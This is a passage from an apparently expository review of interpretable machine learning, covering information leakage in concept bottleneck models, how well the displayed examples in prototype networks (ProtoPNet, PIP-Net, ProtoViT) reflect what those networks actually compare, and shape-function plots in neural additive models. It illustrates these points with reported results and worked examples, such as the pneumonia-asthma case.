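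C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

If the concepts give 2.4 bits of information about a bird's species, and the concepts and the image together give 3 bits, the score is 0.8. A low score suggests that important concepts are missing from the list. But the score is an estimate that depends on how well the side channel and the guessing network have learned their tasks.

Havasi and colleagues reported that the side channel made hard models more accurate without harming their concept predictions or their response to corrections. Ragkousis and Parbhoo object that the side channel's unnamed units, which carry the leaked information, are hard to interpret and may overlap with the named concepts.

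### Decision trees that confine the soft scores

Ragkousis and Parbhoo measure leakage with decision trees, which can also restrict where it occurs. The first tree splits the data using only yes-or-no concepts. A second tree uses soft scores, but only to split the groups that the first tree could not split any further.

In one example, the first tree could not separate the red-bellied from the red-headed woodpecker with the concepts available. The second tree separated them using the encoder's probability for "solid breast pattern", classifying a bird as red-bellied if that probability was below 70%. A user can see that this step depends on the encoder's confidence, and can ignore it and accept the first tree's majority answer.

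The tests of the method used handwritten digits described by measurements such as thickness and slant, birds described by only 45 of the 112 concepts, and intensive care records, where the task was to predict survival. Every model except the ordinary network has a decision tree as its head.

| Model | Digits | Birds | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts | 47.20% | 46.51% | 81.65% |
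| Soft scores in marked branches only | 49.62% | 47.39% | 82.05% |
| Soft scores throughout | 48.42% | 55.59% | 83.05% |
| Marked branches, jointly trained encoder (λ = 0.1) | 83.16% | 56.55% | 82.55% |
| Ordinary network | 99.99% | 84.35% | 92.74% |

On the birds, the marked branches recovered less than one of the nine percentage points separating the hard model from the soft one. The jointly trained encoder did much better on the digits, but its concept accuracy fell from 89.9% to 83.4%. Its scores no longer represent its confidence in a concept, so a rule such as "below 70%" no longer refers to confidence. In a smaller test with three digits, soft scores extended 3 of the 15 branches with the separately trained encoder and 6 with the jointly trained one. In one branch, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 57.7% with 0.23 bits of leakage, and to 80.7% with 0.97 bits.

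Using a tree can also reduce accuracy. With hard concepts on the bird dataset, a neural head that summarizes its decisions as logical rules reached 56.1% accuracy, almost ten points more than the tree. However, when Ragkousis and Parbhoo tested this type of head with soft scores, its rules matched its own predictions only 46.9% of the time. A tree's rules always match its predictions because the tree uses them to make those predictions. Ragkousis and Parbhoo concede that the combined trees become hard to inspect for large datasets.

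### A penalty on extra information

The remedies described so far restrict what the head receives. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead change what the encoder learns to produce. They argue that ordinary training requires a score to contain the concept but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. They add a penalty on the information that a score zⱼ contains about the input x beyond the true concept cⱼ, written I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ). This is an information bottleneck, a penalty that makes a representation discard information irrelevant to its target.

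They cannot compute this quantity directly, so they train the model to make each score predictable from its concept. For yes-or-no concepts, this amounts to giving every score a fixed target tⱼ, which is 3 if the concept is true and −3 if it is false. With some noise added to the scores, the total to minimize is

(error on the answer) + β × (error on the concepts) + γ × Σⱼ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²/2

Raising a true concept's logit from 5 to 10 barely changes an ordinary model's loss, but here it raises the last term from 2γ to 24.5γ. The fixed targets also simplify corrections. A "yes" with probability 1 has an infinite logit, so developers of ordinary logit models have to substitute a large value, typically the 95th percentile of the logits the model has produced. In the new model, they set the score to 3 or −3.

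To test the penalty, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some labeled attributes from the models and measured how much the scores revealed about those attributes. The table gives that amount as a percentage of the uncertainty about the withheld attributes, after subtracting what the true concepts already reveal. The first dataset has pictures of a robot arm, and the last has photographs of animals.

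| Data | Withheld information: ordinary / light penalty / heavy penalty | Answer accuracy: ordinary / light penalty / heavy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 28.1% / 10.7% / 0.0% | 99.9% / 92.7% / 24.9% |
| 3dshapes | 18.1% / 2.5% / 0.0% | 100% / 100% / 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% / 18.0% / 17.6% | 73.8% / 72.4% / 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% / 3.4% / 2.4% | 77.6% / 78.3% / 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% / 1.0% / 0.7% | 91.1% / 90.6% / 88.7% |

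The light penalty on 3dshapes removes most of the withheld information without lowering accuracy, but it leaves the object's shape in the model's scores. The task is to name that shape, and the concepts contain almost no information about it. An autoregressive hard model, which has to rely on the concepts, got 29.7%, so a model that still gets 100% must have the shape itself somewhere in its scores. The test didn't detect this because it covered only the withheld attributes, such as the color of the floor and walls. The heavy penalty did remove the shape, and accuracy fell to about the level of the hard model.

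On CIFAR-10, even the heavy penalty removed very little leakage. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that complete removal is harder on varied images and may depend on the capacity of the image network. The form of the penalty may be another reason. If the encoder assigns a concept probability p of being true, the average penalty is lowest at a score of 3(2p − 1), which is 2.4 for p = 0.9 and 0.6 for p = 0.6. The score therefore still varies with the encoder's uncertainty, which in turn varies with other features of the image. The models got every concept right on the two synthetic datasets but only about 85% on CIFAR-10, which left much more uncertainty for the scores to reflect.

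Hard models didn't do noticeably better than ordinary ones on the withheld-information test. On the robot arm pictures, the autoregressive model's figure was 28.2%, against 28.1% for the ordinary bottleneck. But the test used the numbers inside the encoder, before the model turned them into hard concepts. The encoder contained the information, but the head could not use it, as the hard model's 24.2% accuracy on the same pictures shows.

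The penalty improved how models responded to corrections. In ordinary models, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error. Models with a light or medium penalty responded best when users corrected only some of the concepts. On the animal photographs, where every model already leaked little, the methods hardly differed.

A developer still has to choose γ, usually without labels for the missing attributes. Almudévar and colleagues propose using the oracle impurity score as a guide, because its rank correlation with the withheld information was between 0.66 and 0.90. But each correlation covers only a handful of models, several of which differ only in γ.

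### Limits on the number of concepts

Another option is to let the head use only a few concepts for each class. This prevents it from combining hundreds of weak clues, which is how random concepts can reach high accuracy. Five random scores from a 512-number image summary remove only about 1% (5/512) of the maximum error, according to the bound of Srivastava and colleagues.

In practice the limit is looser than this suggests, because the head can pick the five most useful scores from a long list, and a different five for each class. With 200 bird species, it can use up to 1,000 different scores. This probably helps explain why random concepts still identified most of the birds under such a limit.

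The head may also select the wrong concepts. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes a test that adds irrelevant concepts and counts how often the head selects them at each limit. The scores of these false concepts depend on the real scores. For example, one might be the square of a real score plus random noise. The noise ranges from about 5% to 100% of the variance of the real scores, so some false concepts depend on the real ones much more closely than others.

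Even a perfect choice of concepts doesn't limit how much information one soft score contains. In a jointly trained model, strictly limiting the number of concepts could increase leakage, since Parisini and colleagues found that models with shorter concept lists usually leaked more.

### Benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Concept lists in real applications are almost always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can name every relevant attribute in advance. A model with an incomplete list cannot be accurate without leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga assumes that a large loss of accuracy is unacceptable even if it makes the model more interpretable, and cites user studies in support.

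He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation Ĉᵢ consists of a part C̄ᵢ that a correction changes and a remainder Rᵢ that it does not change. R is all the remainders together, and the subscript −i means "all concepts except i".

Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Localization: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Sufficiency means that the remainder contains all the information in the input that helps predict the answer and is missing from the true concepts. Localization means that the correctable part of a concept adds as much information about the answer as the true concept would. A model in which an unnamed unit duplicates "black wings" fails localization, because the named score adds no information beyond what that unit already provides.

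Neither condition guarantees that the head uses the named part. To encourage this, he adds a loss that trains the model under full intervention:

L_int = average of L_y( f(g(x | C := c)), y )

Here L_y is the usual error on the answer, and g(x | C := c) is the encoder's output after all the named concepts have been set to their true values. In each training step, the head makes two predictions, one from the encoder's own scores and one with every concept corrected. The weight λ_int sets how much the second prediction counts. This extra step added only about 10% to the training time of a concept embedding model. As λ_int grows without limit, the method approaches independent training.

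The loss can help when an unnamed unit u detects black wings as accurately as the named score ĉ does, so that ordinary training doesn't favor either. Full intervention replaces ĉ with the true value, while u is still sometimes wrong, so the error is lowest when the head relies on the named concept.

This works only if u makes mistakes on the training images. A large side channel can memorize them, and then u is also always right. Espinosa Zarlenga ran into this problem with a set of scene photographs that has 717 classes and only about 20 images per class. When training on this set, he randomly switched off 75% of the unnamed units at a time to prevent memorization and push the head towards the named concepts.

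Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimizing L_int achieves sufficiency, one half of the definition, but the proof assumes that corrections are already localized. He only hypothesizes that localization, the other half, will occur, because neural networks tend to learn simpler solutions and using the corrected scores is simpler than encoding the same concepts again elsewhere.

### The birds experiment

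The main test uses the bird model with 22 named concepts, drawn from 7 of the 28 attribute groups, and 500 unnamed units. The model has a linear head and was trained with λ_int = 5. The non-leaky baseline is the independently trained model with only the 22 concept scores.

| | Leaky model | Non-leaky model |
|---|---|---|
| Species correct | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Concept AUC | 0.937 | 0.939 |
| Five largest weights per species shared with a non-leaky model | 4.31 | 4.45 |

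The last row addresses the objection that a leaky model reasons differently from a non-leaky one. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga counted how many of the five inputs with the largest weights in the leaky model's head were also in the non-leaky model's top five. The average was 4.31, close to the 4.45 for two non-leaky models that differed only in their random starting values. Without L_int, the overlap was 2.01, so the loss clearly changed how the head uses its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why anyone should call the non-leaky model interpretable but not the leaky one.

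A ranking of the largest weights ignores the combined effect of the smaller ones. Suppose the five largest weights for a species are all on named concepts and equal 2, while 500 unnamed units each have a weight of 0.1. If every input lies between 0 and 1, the five named concepts can contribute at most 10 points to the score, while the unnamed units can contribute up to 50. The top five would include only named concepts, even though the unnamed units together could affect the score more.

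The accuracy figures suggest that the unnamed units decide many cases. The leaky model is 25.7 percentage points more accurate than the non-leaky one, so on at least 25.7% of the photographs it is right and the non-leaky model is wrong. Its concept predictions are no better, so the unnamed units probably produce those extra correct answers. A user who reads the 22 concepts would see no reason for them.

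Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that with an incomplete list of concepts even a non-leaky model can't fully explain its predictions. The second claim seems wrong for a model with hard concepts, because its prediction follows entirely from the concepts it displays. Those concepts are not enough to identify the true species, which is why the model is wrong so often.

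Another of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments weakens the value of interventions as evidence. He took an ordinary black-box network, chose 22 of its internal units, and trained it with L_int but without any loss that tied those units to the concepts. The network learned to respond to corrections on the 22 units, which also came to predict the concepts moderately well, with an average AUC of 0.81. He presents this as support for L_int, since it shows that the loss alone can partly localize the concepts in those units. But the units were not a bottleneck, so the rest of the network could still influence the answer freely. A good response to corrections therefore shows that the concepts affect the answer, but not how much other information affects it too.

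### The cancer-treatment example

Parisini and colleagues argue that leakage makes interventions unsafe. In their cancer-treatment model, a pathologist who corrects an overestimated tumor grade also deletes any sign of spread that leaked into that score. If the model chooses between local and whole-body treatment, it may then switch to local treatment for a patient whose cancer has spread.

Benign leakage is meant to prevent exactly this. In a constructed version, an unnamed unit u holds the information about spread, and the model recommends whole-body treatment if

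1.0 × (high grade) + 2.0 × u − 1.5 > 0

For a patient with u = 0.9 and a high grade, the total is 1.3. Correcting the grade to low reduces the total to 0.3, and the recommendation stays the same, as it should. The correction doesn't remove the sign of spread, because that was never in the score the pathologist changed. So the example is a strong argument against leakage inside a correctable score, but a much weaker one against a separate side channel.

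One of Espinosa Zarlenga's own results supports this distinction. He used L_int to train ordinary joint bottlenecks on animal photographs, with only 9 of the 85 concepts. Before any corrections, they were more accurate than the non-leaky model, but their accuracy fell as he corrected concepts. The extra information could be stored only in the concept scores, so the corrections overwrote it.

The constructed model still has a problem that corrections don't reveal. Changing the grade always moves the total by 1 point, as a pathologist might expect, but it changes the recommendation only if u, the unnamed unit, is between 0.25 and 0.75. Outside that range, u alone determines the recommendation, which is whole-body treatment for higher values and local treatment for lower ones. Someone who tested the model by correcting the grade for many patients would find that accuracy improves, and might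 conclude that the model uses its concepts properly.

That matters because nobody knows what u measures. Suppose one hospital in the training data treats most of the advanced cases and stains its samples slightly darker. Stain color would then predict the treatment, and u could represent stain color instead of spread. At a hospital with different stains, the recommendations would be wrong, and correcting the named concepts couldn't remove the cause. Sufficiency doesn't exclude this, because it requires the remainder to keep everything in the input that predicts the answer in the training data, including misleading clues like the stain.

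Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges the claims that leakage helps models learn shortcuts, which are clues that work in the training data but fail elsewhere, and that it can make corrections much less effective when the data change. He calls these concerns legitimate and says he will not try to disprove them, but adds that shortcuts affect neural networks in general. The slides for his conference presentation, *Position* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), express doubt about two claims against leakage, on interventions and interpretability, but not about the third, on safety. A black box can learn the same shortcut, but people may choose a concept model for medical use because they expect to notice shortcuts in it, and a side channel takes that advantage away.

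### Which uses the evidence supports

Espinosa Zarlenga's results apply best to a model that helps people classify inputs similar to its training data. Someone who identifies birds from photographs probably gains more from a model that is right 73% of the time and can explain part of its answer than from one that is right 48% of the time. They can also tell the model that the wings are black and expect its answer to improve. Espinosa Zarlenga obtained similar results for hybrid and concept embedding models on other image datasets, including one with automatically generated concept labels.

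The results don't cover decisions where someone has to know that nothing outside the list affected the outcome. A clinician who must justify a treatment, or a lender who must show that an application failed for the stated reasons, has to explain the individual decision. Neither average accuracy after corrections nor the five largest weights provide that explanation. The experiments also don't test whether a well-trained side channel still works at a new hospital.

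The evidence from Parisini and colleagues is strongest for models where people read and correct the same scores that carry the leaked information, such as jointly trained bottlenecks. In these models, a low concept error gives users false confidence, and correcting a score can do harm. The evidence applies less to hybrid models trained with L_int, where corrections leave the unnamed units unchanged.

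Havasi and colleagues' side channel can be switched off, and doing the same in such hybrids would be more informative than either side's averages. One can run the model on each case with the channel on and then off, and flag the case if the answer changes. In the constructed cancer model, this would identify many of the patients whose recommendation depends on u, and a clinician could then look for signs of spread before accepting it. Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't report how often the bird model's answers would change without its 500 unnamed units.

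## Prototype networks: when the displayed example is not what the model compares

A prototype network has no named concepts. The original design, ProtoPNet, also has no side channel, because its head receives only similarities to stored examples. But the encoder determines which patches count as similar, and a reader can't see how.

### ProtoPNet's scores and training

ProtoPNet scores each prototype by its closest match in a 7-by-7 grid of image features, then adds up the weighted scores for each species. Each prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. The photograph is 224 by 224 pixels, and each grid cell holds 128, 256 or 512 numbers. The bird model has 2,000 prototypes. The clay-colored sparrow's scores of 3.954 and 1.447 correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

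For one red-bellied woodpecker, Chen and colleagues report a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 to a prototype of its wing. With weights of 1, these two similarities would contribute 10.891 points.

Training has three stages. In the first, developers hold the head fixed and train the encoder and the prototypes to minimize

(error on the answer) + λ₁ × (cluster cost) + λ₂ × (separation cost)

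The cluster cost is low when every training image has a patch close to some prototype of its own species. The separation cost is low when each image's patches are far from the prototypes of other species. The second stage, called projection, ties each prototype to a real training patch. In the third stage, the developers retrain the head and push its negative weights towards zero, so that the model relies less on reasoning such as "this is species A because it doesn't look like species B".

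Before projection, a prototype is a list of numbers that may not match any real picture. Chen and colleagues prove that projection doesn't change correct, confident predictions if it moves the prototypes only slightly and certain other conditions hold. After projection, the displayed patch has exactly the prototype's features. A reader then knows which picture the numbers came from, but not which properties of the picture they describe.

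The two loss terms don't ensure that patches the model treats as similar look alike, because neither term measures visual resemblance. They train the encoder to place patches of the same species close together and patches of different species far apart. The model can therefore treat two patches as similar because of any property that differs between species.

### The encoder's notion of similarity

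In a constructed example, the encoder describes a patch with two numbers, one for how striped the bird's head is and one for how blurred the picture is. The prototype is a sharp picture of a striped head, with features (0.9, 0.1). A blurred picture of an equally striped head has features (0.9, 0.7) and a similarity of 1.33. A sharp picture of a much plainer head has features (0.5, 0.1) and a similarity of 1.98. The plainer head gets the higher score, and the model's display doesn't show that blur affected the result. A real encoder describes each patch with at least 128 unnamed numbers.

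In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that the explanation works only if the model scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. They tested this with JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding fine detail and leaves faint traces that people hardly notice. They heavily compressed the training images of 100 randomly chosen bird species out of 200, but not those of the others. A similar difference could arise by accident if the images of some classes came from a different source. They then trained ProtoPNets with three encoders.

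| Encoder | Ordinary training and test images | Half the species compressed in training and test | Same training, no compression in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.75% | 80.19% | 44.75% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.58% | 82.14% | 46.12% |
| VGG-19 | 76.39% | 81.08% | 49.60% |

Whether a photograph is compressed indicates which half of the species list the bird belongs to, which is 1 bit of information. Accuracy was 3 to 5 percentage points higher with compression than with ordinary images, and fell by 31 to 36 points when the compression was removed. Photographs of the 100 species that were not compressed in training were identical in both tests, so the entire loss came from the other half, where accuracy must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 points.

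The explanations didn't show that the models depended on compression. For a compressed photograph, the display paired a plausible patch of the bird with a plausible prototype. When Hoffmann and colleagues removed the compression from three example photographs, the leading prototype's score dropped sharply and other prototypes often took the top places. These are only three photographs, but the accuracy figures cover the whole test set. An ordinary network would probably have learned the same shortcut, but people choose an interpretable model partly to catch shortcuts of this kind. Rudin discussed a similar clue, the word "portable" on X-rays.

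As a remedy, Hoffmann and colleagues randomly compressed training images, regardless of species. Accuracy with and without compression then differed by less than two points, and the scores became steadier, though not completely stable. Developers can use this remedy only against a disturbance they have thought of.

Another approach is to add information to the display. *This Looks Like That, Because … Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) measures how much different visual characteristics contributed to the similarity the model computed between a patch and a prototype. These measurements can help when a prototype's picture alone would mislead a user.

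### PIP-Net

In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) trace the problem to training on class labels. They imagine pictures of children who are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog and sad if it contains neither. A model like ProtoPNet could learn a single prototype for both the sun and the dog, because both indicate the same class. The model would treat the two as similar, though nobody would say they look alike.

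PIP-Net doesn't store feature vectors to compare with. For each patch, the encoder produces one number per prototype, and these numbers add up to 1, like probabilities that the patch belongs to each prototype. The model then keeps each prototype's highest value anywhere in the image, p_d, and computes the score for class k as

score_k = Σ_d w_dk · p_d, with every w_dk ≥ 0

A prototype with p = 0.9 and a weight of 2 adds 1.8 to a class's score. Prototypes can never lower a score, so an image without parts that resemble the prototypes scores close to zero for every class, and the model can abstain.

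The main change is in how the encoder learns similarity. Before it learns any classes, developers show it two versions of the same image, altered in ways that people would consider unimportant. If z′ and z″ are the lists of numbers for the same patch in the two versions, the loss for that patch is

−log(z′ · z″)

With two prototypes, a patch that gets (0.9, 0.1) in both versions has a loss of 0.20. If the second version gets (0.1, 0.9) instead, the loss is 1.71. The encoder could reduce this loss to zero by assigning every patch to the same prototype, so a second term requires each prototype to appear in every batch of images.

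This teaches the encoder to ignore the alterations developers chose. It doesn't directly require two different patches with the same prototype to look alike, and later work suggests the problem is smaller but remains. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) rated PIP-Net the most interpretable of the models it compared. It found that ProtoPNet had mostly learned low-level image characteristics instead of parts of the object. It also found that pruning didn't consistently remove background prototypes, although Chen and colleagues had said developers could prune them automatically.

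According to *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), PIP-Net users often come across prototypes that don't show a clear concept, and some prototypes show different things in different images. The paper proposes adapting the prototypes to the individual user. *PiPViT* (2025), which deals with retinal scans, notes that PIP-Net can still rely on clinically irrelevant artifacts.

### Why the highlighted patch can be the wrong one

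ProtoPNet displays the prototype and the part of the new photograph that matched it. To find that part, it enlarges the 7-by-7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest values. This treats each cell as if it described only the 32-by-32-pixel square at its position, but the cell's receptive field (all the pixels that can influence it) is usually much larger.

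Receptive fields grow with each layer of a convolutional network because a typical layer computes each cell from a 3-by-3 block of cells in the layer below. If five such layers each halve the width of the grid, they reduce an image 224 pixels wide to a grid 7 cells wide, and each cell depends on a square 63 pixels wide. Each further 3-by-3 layer that keeps the grid at this size adds 64 pixels to the width of that square. After three more layers, the square is 255 pixels wide, so the middle cell can respond to any pixel in the photograph. Real encoders often have many more layers.

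In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) define misalignment as the largest change that altering only pixels outside the box can cause in a prototype's similarity map. If that change is zero, the box contains everything that affects the comparison. They estimated misalignment on the bird test photographs by searching for changes outside the box that would lower the score of the best-matching prototype.

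On average, the search lowered ProtoPNet's top similarity by 23.7%, and 13.5 prototypes of other species then scored higher than the prototype that had ranked first. The table also includes three successors of ProtoPNet and gives results for each model before and after a repair.

| Model | Fall in top similarity | Accuracy before / after the changes | Fall after repair | Accuracy before / after, repaired |
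|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4% / 68.2% | 1.7% | 76.5% / 74.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6% / 75.8% | 0.1% | 82.6% / 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 80.8% / 76.0% | 8.4% | 81.2% / 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 82.5% / 70.4% | 1.7% | 82.9% / 78.0% |

Most image networks are sensitive to deliberately chosen changes like these, so the results show that pixels outside the box can affect the score, but not how much they affect it in ordinary photographs. With VGG16, which has a narrower receptive field, ProtoPNet's top similarity fell by only 7.0%, which supports the receptive-field explanation.

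To repair this, developers can cover random rectangles of the images during training, which alone reduced the fall for ProtoPNet to 5.0% and raised its accuracy to 78.6%. They can also run each image through the network a second time with everything outside the box blacked out, and penalize any change in the similarity map. This takes about 40% more training time. The encoder learns to rely less on distant pixels, but they remain within its receptive field.

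*ProtoMask* (2025) still describes receptive fields that cover the whole image as a problem of current models. Its method first divides the image into segments, then restricts the explanation to an informative segment.

### ProtoViT

Newer prototype networks often use a vision transformer as their encoder. The transformer cuts the image into patches, but each layer combines information from all the patches, so each patch's receptive field covers the whole image from the first layer.

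Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, built ProtoViT on such an encoder. Each of its prototypes consists of several small parts, which can follow the shape of a bird's throat better than a rectangle can. The model first finds the part and image patch that match best, then matches the remaining parts one at a time, each to a nearby patch. It measures each match by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two feature vectors point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The prototype's score is the sum of these values, scaled up if the model has dropped some parts. If three of four parts remain and have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 2.4 × 4/3 = 3.2. As in ProtoPNet, projection ties every part to a real training patch.

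The features that ProtoViT compares are not purely local, however. For each patch i, it computes

(features of patch i) − (summary of the whole image)

Ma and colleagues consider the summary unsuitable for direct comparison with prototypes because it is difficult to visualize. But the subtraction makes it part of every comparison, and performance dropped substantially when they left it out. If two birds have identical throats but different backgrounds, their summaries will usually differ, and so may their similarity to a "throat" prototype, even though the display outlines only the throat. Ma and colleagues report that their analyses confirm the explanations are faithful.

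### The HIVE study

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such explanations help people judge a model's answers. Its 19 studies, each with 50 online participants, compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with two methods that produce heat maps. The studies used bird photographs and hid the species names so that participants would have to rely on the explanations.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. With ProtoPNet, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. In the other task, they saw explanations for four candidate species and chose the species they thought was right. On photographs that ProtoPNet had classified correctly, they chose correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With heat maps from GradCAM, a separate method applied to an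 ordinary black-box network, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time.

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust predictions even when the predictions are wrong. Participants accepted 53.6% of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, so the result shows more clearly that they couldn't recognize its errors than that they believed them. They accepted more of the wrong predictions with ProtoTree (62.8%) and GradCAM (67.2%).

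Participants also rated how similar each ProtoPNet prototype was to the matching part of the photograph. Their ratings had rank correlations of −0.25 and −0.52 with the model's scores in the two tasks, and neither was statistically significant (p = 0.49 and 0.12). These figures suggest only about ten data points, so they are weak evidence about how human ratings of similarity relate to the model's scores.

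*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for asking participants to rate vague qualities too finely, hiding the similarity scores, and grouping the prototypes by class, which is not how many of these models reach a decision. Kim and colleagues also call for studies with experts in real applications. Their participants still valued explanations. For low-risk uses, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate, on average, before they would prefer it. For high-risk uses, they wanted it to be 10.9 points more accurate.

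### More recent designs

Some newer work tries to make prototypes cover more of the object. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) argues that unconstrained prototypes tend to settle on the single region that best separates the classes, and that extra penalties are not enough to prevent this. In *Diverse by Design*, Lin (2026) gives each prototype its own attention unit and trains the model to focus on the foreground. The model reached 81.69% accuracy on the bird photographs. But prototypes in different places can still respond to properties that their pictures don't suggest.

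Other researchers make the explanation more rigorous. A display usually shows a few of the best matches, although ProtoPNet's answer can depend on all 2,000. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) computes explanations from encoder features and prototypes that are sufficient to guarantee the prediction, so they don't omit a comparison that could have changed it. *Beyond L₂* (2026) extends the method to newer architectures that use other similarity measures. These explanations still rely on the encoder's features, so they wouldn't show a user that a match in the compression experiment depended on compression.

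Baniecki and Biecek's *Birds look like cars* (2025) reports that deliberately manipulated bird classifiers kept most of their accuracy with car images as prototypes, and that explanations could fail to show behavior tied to a trigger.

### No true value for a prototype

None of this is leakage in the strict sense, which is defined relative to a concept's true value. An evaluator can measure leakage in a score for "black wings" by comparing the information in the score with the information in the true wing color, which annotators can supply. This gives concept models a partial safeguard. Prototypes have no such labels, so a patch that shows a sparrow's head could stand for the stripe over the eye, the beak, the color or the sharpness of the photograph. A similarity of 3.954 is correct by definition, because it measures how close two feature vectors are.

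An evaluator could choose a meaning for each prototype and label the test images accordingly, but the result would depend on that choice. Suppose a prototype in the compression experiment responds only to striped heads in compressed photographs. If the evaluator calls it "striped head", the score contains extra information about compression. If they call it "striped head in a compressed photograph", nothing leaks, although the model and its predictions are the same.

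Similarity scores have no true value, which also limits what users can correct. In a concept bottleneck model, they can set "black wings" to "no" when the bird's wings are white. In a prototype network, they can remove a prototype or change its weight, but they have no correct similarity score to enter. An evaluator can still change one property of an image, such as its compression or background, and check whether the scores change.

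## Neural additive models: what the curves show and what they leave open

A neural additive model for tabular data has no shared encoder, which removes the main source of hidden information in concept bottlenecks and prototype networks. Its score is β + f₁(x₁) + … + f_K(x_K), where a separate small network computes each curve f. If the network for age returns 0.4 for an age of 52, it adds 0.4 to the score of every 52-year-old, whatever their other features are. A lookup table of its outputs could replace the network without changing any prediction. Leakage scores don't apply because each input is the recorded value of a feature rather than an encoder's estimate of it.

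Adding 1 to f₁ and subtracting 1 from f₂ would leave every score the same. To remove this ambiguity, Agarwal and colleagues shift each curve so its average over the training data is zero, and add the difference to the constant β. A positive value on a curve then means the feature raises this person's score compared with the average.

### The asthma curve

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate system with readable rules had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying.

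This was a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would send home the kind of patients who had survived because of intensive care. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same rule. They could have corrected it, but they had no way to find out what other dangerous rules the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression.

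In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to this problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* with an additive model. They built its curves from small decision trees instead of neural networks and added ten terms for pairs of features. They used data on 14,199 patients with 46 features each, and the model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two black-box methods. The model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but this rule was one of 56 terms that a person could inspect. A developer can repair the model by deleting the term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk.

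Caruana and colleagues already knew about the asthma rule, so finding it again is a fairly easy test. It is more impressive that they also found new suspicious patterns in the plots. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, possibly because patients with these conditions receive earlier or more aggressive care.

Recognizing such a problem takes medical knowledge as well as a plot. In a model of deaths in intensive care, Agarwal and colleagues found that AIDS lowered the predicted risk. Doctors told them this was probably right, because AIDS is one of the more treatable reasons for intensive care. The AIDS term looks like the asthma term, but it is reasonable for predicting deaths among patients already in intensive care, whereas using the asthma term to decide whom to admit would be dangerous. Agarwal and colleagues warn that additive models are not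 causal. The plots don't show why the data contain a pattern or what would happen if a doctor changed a patient's blood pressure.

### Values with a second meaning

A recorded value can carry information that isn't clear from the feature's name. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a recorded heart rate of 0, and none has one between 40 and 120. Apparently the hospitals considered rates in that range normal and entered them as 0.

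The intensive care data contain a subtler case, in a feature that measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Doctors often didn't measure it in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data filled the gaps with the average, 332. A value of exactly 332 usually means that a doctor saw no need for the test. This resembles leakage, since the model can use the value to learn about something other than lung function, but the extra information was in the data before training began. It is also visible in the curve, where predicted risk drops sharply at 332.

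Whether a reader sees the drop depends on how developers fit the curve. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found that tree-based curves showed it, while smooth splines could not. The spline was distorted between 300 and 600 and underestimated risk for patients in that range, yet its AUC was 0.828, against 0.834 for the tree-based model. A doctor would probably find the smooth curve more plausible, although it hides both the data problem and the resulting error.

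### Concurvity

Suppose a table contains the same measurement twice, such as a patient's weight from two copies of one record. For any function h,

f₁(x) + f₂(x) = [f₁(x) + h(x)] + [f₂(x) − h(x)]

so the model can add h to one curve and subtract it from the other without changing any prediction. If each kilogram should add 0.1 points, one model might put all of this on the first copy. Another might add 0.5 points per kilogram for the first copy and subtract 0.4 for the second. Someone who looked only at the second plot would conclude that heavier patients have lower scores.

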